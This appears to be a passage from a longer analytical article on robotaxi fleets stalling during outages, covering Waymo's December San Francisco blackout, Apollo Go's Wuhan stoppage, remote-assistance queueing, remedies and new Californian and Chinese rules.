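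Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and stayed where it was until someone answered. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests came so close together that a backlog built up. Waymo's post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company had introduced these confirmation checks out of caution in the early days of its service.

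Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulators a timeline. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some of them because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and sped up parking the cars or bringing them back.

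*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account on behalf of the agency and the fire, police and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another car blocked Grant Avenue in front of a fire crew, and a dispatcher calling about it was on hold at 5:45 p.m. and still on hold at 5:53.

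Mayor Daniel Lurie instead texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had listed were clear, and apologised that nobody had told him earlier.

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

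### 1,593 stops, not 1,593 cars

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars entered the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two each. The number of stops is the most widely quoted figure from the blackout, but it is often misreported as a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled cars.

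After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city has records of its own crews moving cars in at least four incidents, and thinks the true number is higher because the crews had more urgent work than filling in reports.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many of the 1,593 stops a slow answer caused. The count includes some cars that were stuck in traffic, but leaves out a car that blocked a junction for 90 seconds. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that the company has not disclosed how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many stalled at junctions. Waymo at first refused to release even the number of stalls, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum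 on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

But even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings must have gone without one.

### How one cause fills the queue

Queueing models usually assume that calls arrive independently. That assumption fails in a blackout, because every car that reaches a dark traffic signal encounters the same problem. In a single evening, half the fleet may cross a threshold for requesting help that was calibrated on normal days.

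Suppose 200 cars share five operators, who each take 30 seconds to answer a call. Together, the operators can answer ten calls a minute. When the power fails, each moving car starts calling about a dark traffic signal once every ten minutes on average. The fleet now makes 20 calls a minute, twice as many as the operators can answer. The table leaves out all other calls and the effects of chance.

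| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new caller |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 3.9 min |
| 10 | 63 | 6.3 min |
| 20 | 86 | 8.6 min |
| 30 | 95 | 9.5 min |

The queue levels off at 100 cars because the 100 still moving make only ten calls a minute. Half the fleet is then stopped, even though each question takes only half a minute to answer.

Stopped cars can make this worse. If they jam the junctions, an operator needs longer to understand each picture. If each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the queue levels off at 133 cars and the wait doubles to 20 minutes. Cars stuck behind the stopped ones may also call for help, which would lengthen the queue further.

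Waymo's account confirms most of this sequence: a surge of requests, slow answers, standing cars and more congestion. It doesn't show how many further calls the congestion caused. The outage peaked at about 3 p.m. but the requests surged at about 5, which suggests that the size of the outage was not the only factor. Evening traffic may have contributed, and so may darkness, since the sun sets just before 5 in San Francisco in late December.

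The order in which operators answer calls also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, notes in his short commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck nose to tail and an operator answers the rear car first, none of them moves. Before Waymo had explained the jams, Smith suspected that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

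Calls to the hotline waited in a second queue, and Waymo told the city that the surge had slowed answers there too. The hotline had also failed before the surge, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

### Wuhan, where calls may not have got through

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. According to a police notice quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the preliminary cause was a system fault, no one was injured and the investigation was continuing.

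A press article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that about 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, including two ring roads, and that other vehicles rear-ended some of them. It attributes the stops to a lost connection between the cars and the company's servers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number as at least 100 cars.

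If the press account is right, extra operators would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. In San Francisco, however, requests got through but had to wait. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout there also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have had both problems. But Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

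When driving systems stopped working in Wuhan, a voice line still worked in some cars. One passenger quoted by FintecDaily saw a message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the SOS button and reached customer service in seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, and the passenger opened the door and walked away. Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to 凤凰网科技, and got no effective help from either the SOS button or the back-seat telephone.

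Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. Apollo Go's cars returned to some outer districts in August, but by early September the company had not disclosed the cause. San Francisco's service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

### Was the blackout an operational failure?

In its filing, Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and argued that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulators' current rule-making. But at a city hearing in March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" and, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, admitted that Waymo "did not perform well". The Voice of San Francisco quoted him as saying that Waymo had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol was to get riders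 to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

Philip Koopman, the vehicle-safety researcher who commented on the Austin school bus case, told Fortune that the cars' software had probably not failed. He called the jams an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance in the Chronicle's report and argued that the jams could have been avoided if the cars had been free to proceed without a human check.

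The evidence fits Koopman's diagnosis better than Waymo's. Traffic lights fail in every large power cut, and Waymo had designed both the checks and the staffing. But Koopman may not criticize the software enough, since it left cars stopped at junctions while they waited.

Smith objects to this. Under the engineering standard SAE J3016, a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on somebody to take over. Smith says a car that would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic", where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3. A company can currently describe stopping almost anywhere as the cautious choice, and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

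### Testing the remedies

The quickest way to shorten the queue is to remove the reason for calling. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark traffic signals to the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If marking the region prevented 80 percent of the calls in the example with 200 cars, they would fall from 20 a minute to four, and the five operators would be idle more than half the time.

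The instruction also removes a safeguard, the human check. If one crossing in 1,000 became dangerous without it, 7,000 crossings would include seven dangerous ones. The taxi alliance cites onlookers' reports that Waymo cars drove through dark junctions without stopping, though these are second-hand accounts from social media. Each instruction also deals with only one cause. Knowing how to treat a dark signal would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed.

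Another remedy is to let one answer serve many cars. Suppose the 200 cars are driving among 40 junctions with dark signals, and an operator's answer about a junction holds for five minutes. The operators then need to give at most eight answers a minute, which is within their capacity however many cars arrive. This works for lasting facts, such as "this signal has no power", but not for "the way is clear", which can stop being true in a second. Sharing answers also spreads mistakes, so if an operator wrongly reports that a signal is dark, every car that arrives in the next five minutes may treat a working red light as a stop sign.

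Extra staff help if they arrive quickly. Ten operators instead of five would keep the average wait in the example well under a minute. But if the second five log in after half an hour, 95 cars are already waiting, and the queue takes another 23 minutes to fall below ten. The reserve therefore has to be trained people who can start within minutes, such as supervisors or trainers doing other work. Jain told the city that Waymo can increase remote assistance to match demand, but Cooper could not say at the hearing how many people the company had added for surges. Extra staff would not help cars that have lost their connection.

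Koopman's remedy was for cars to leave the road early. In the example, the wait passes two minutes only 2.2 minutes after the surge begins, so a manager who first has to notice the problem and call a meeting will act too late. Waymo has added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Well over half of the 200 cars in the example must pull over, because if only 100 do, the rest still make ten calls a minute, enough to keep every operator constantly busy.

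Cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark junctions, which may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Parking many of the cars nearby would have been better. Waymo did tell cars to pull over, and brought them back in waves.

A storm on 18 November 2026 tested the effect of pausing service earlier. Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams. The disruption looks much milder than during the blackout, but floods and power cuts are too different for the comparison to prove that pausing early was the reason.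 A company that pauses for every small outage will also often strand customers unnecessarily.

The last remedy is a safe stop that doesn't block traffic. A car that may need help at a junction can pull in at the kerb before reaching it and call from there. This keeps waiting cars from causing jams that lengthen the queue, though it doesn't shorten the queue itself. Stopping this way is also the only one of these remedies that could have worked in Wuhan after the connection failed, because a car can do it alone. But city kerbs are often full, and an elevated road may have no hard shoulder. There the car has to keep driving on its own sensors until it finds a better place to stop, perhaps slowly and with its hazard lights on. A company whose cars can't do this should be wary of sending them onto such roads.

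A robotaxi company's first priority is making sure its cars can stop safely, because this limits the harm when every other remedy fails. Fleet-wide instructions come next, because they can remove most of the calls within minutes. Surge staff are a useful reserve for causes nobody foresaw.

### New rules in California and China

In 2024, more than a year before the blackout, California passed AB 1777, a law on driverless cars and emergencies. The state's new regulations require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the cars have two minutes to leave. These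 emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The 30-second rule would have prohibited the 53-minute hold, but it might not have saved the ambulance much time. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. Their problem was that nobody moved the car, and answering the phone quickly doesn't guarantee that somebody will. The rule also applies only to people who phone the company, not to cars waiting for an operator.

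The two-minute rule deals more directly with the case on Grant Avenue. The city sent messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., yet at 5:43 a Waymo car was blocking the street. If the first message had been an order under the new rules, the car would have had to be gone by 5:34. But a car boxed in by traffic, or one that has lost its connection, can't leave in time.

San Francisco has asked regulators to go further by requiring emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city departments, and data on where cars stall and for how long. Missy Cummings, who helped correct the fan-out formula, has argued that the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

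Regulators have so far mostly reviewed Waymo's written submissions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of the company's service in August. Staff had asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions and found that its answer addressed the request. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in San Francisco. Staff ruled that this was outside the scope of their review because the DMV oversees the cars' safety on the road. Broader policy questions are left to the rule-making in which San Francisco filed its requests.

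China's planned mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems would require a car to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. According to 凤凰网科技, a company could not leave the problem to remote assistance. The drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, and the standard was not yet binding at that point.

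The Chinese approach handles a surge better, because it still protects other road users when no operator can be reached. Its weakness is that the word "reasonable" is open to interpretation. Apollo Go's cars already had a strategy for lost connections, which was to stop where they were. Unless the standard or its tests rule out stopping in a fast lane, a company might argue that its cars already comply.

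### Pavement and hospital robots

Smaller robots can cause the same kind of surge. Snow can stop every delivery robot in a district, a network fault can cut off all the robots in a hospital, and a faulty software update can make a fleet malfunction in several cities at once.

When a pedestrian signal is out, a pavement delivery robot can wait at the corner for half an hour, and the main harm is that the food gets cold. A company can therefore readily tell its whole fleet to stay off the roads. Robots already halfway across should instead be told to finish crossing if the way is clear. Passers-by can also push most of these robots aside, unlike cars, as long as the wheels turn freely when the robot shuts down.

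Collecting stranded robots may take longer than the outage. If one person needs ten minutes to reach and load each of 20 robots, collecting them all takes more than three hours. Letting the robots wait for the connection to return and then drive home would usually be quicker, with people sent only to those in somebody's way.

A hospital has few robots, but the people who help them may all be busy. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency line received about 40 percent more calls than average. Porters and nurses would face a similar rush if a power cut stopped the lifts, just when the robots began asking them for help. A robot in a corridor could also hold up a bed during an evacuation. When a fire alarm sounds or the network fails, the software should therefore send each robot to the nearest alcove, using a map stored on the robot. It should also give the porters one list of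 the robots' locations instead of a separate call from each. Only a robot carrying something urgent, such as a blood sample, should still call.

A hospital or delivery company can rehearse a network outage at little cost by switching off the robots' network in one building or district at a quiet hour, then going to see where each robot has stopped.
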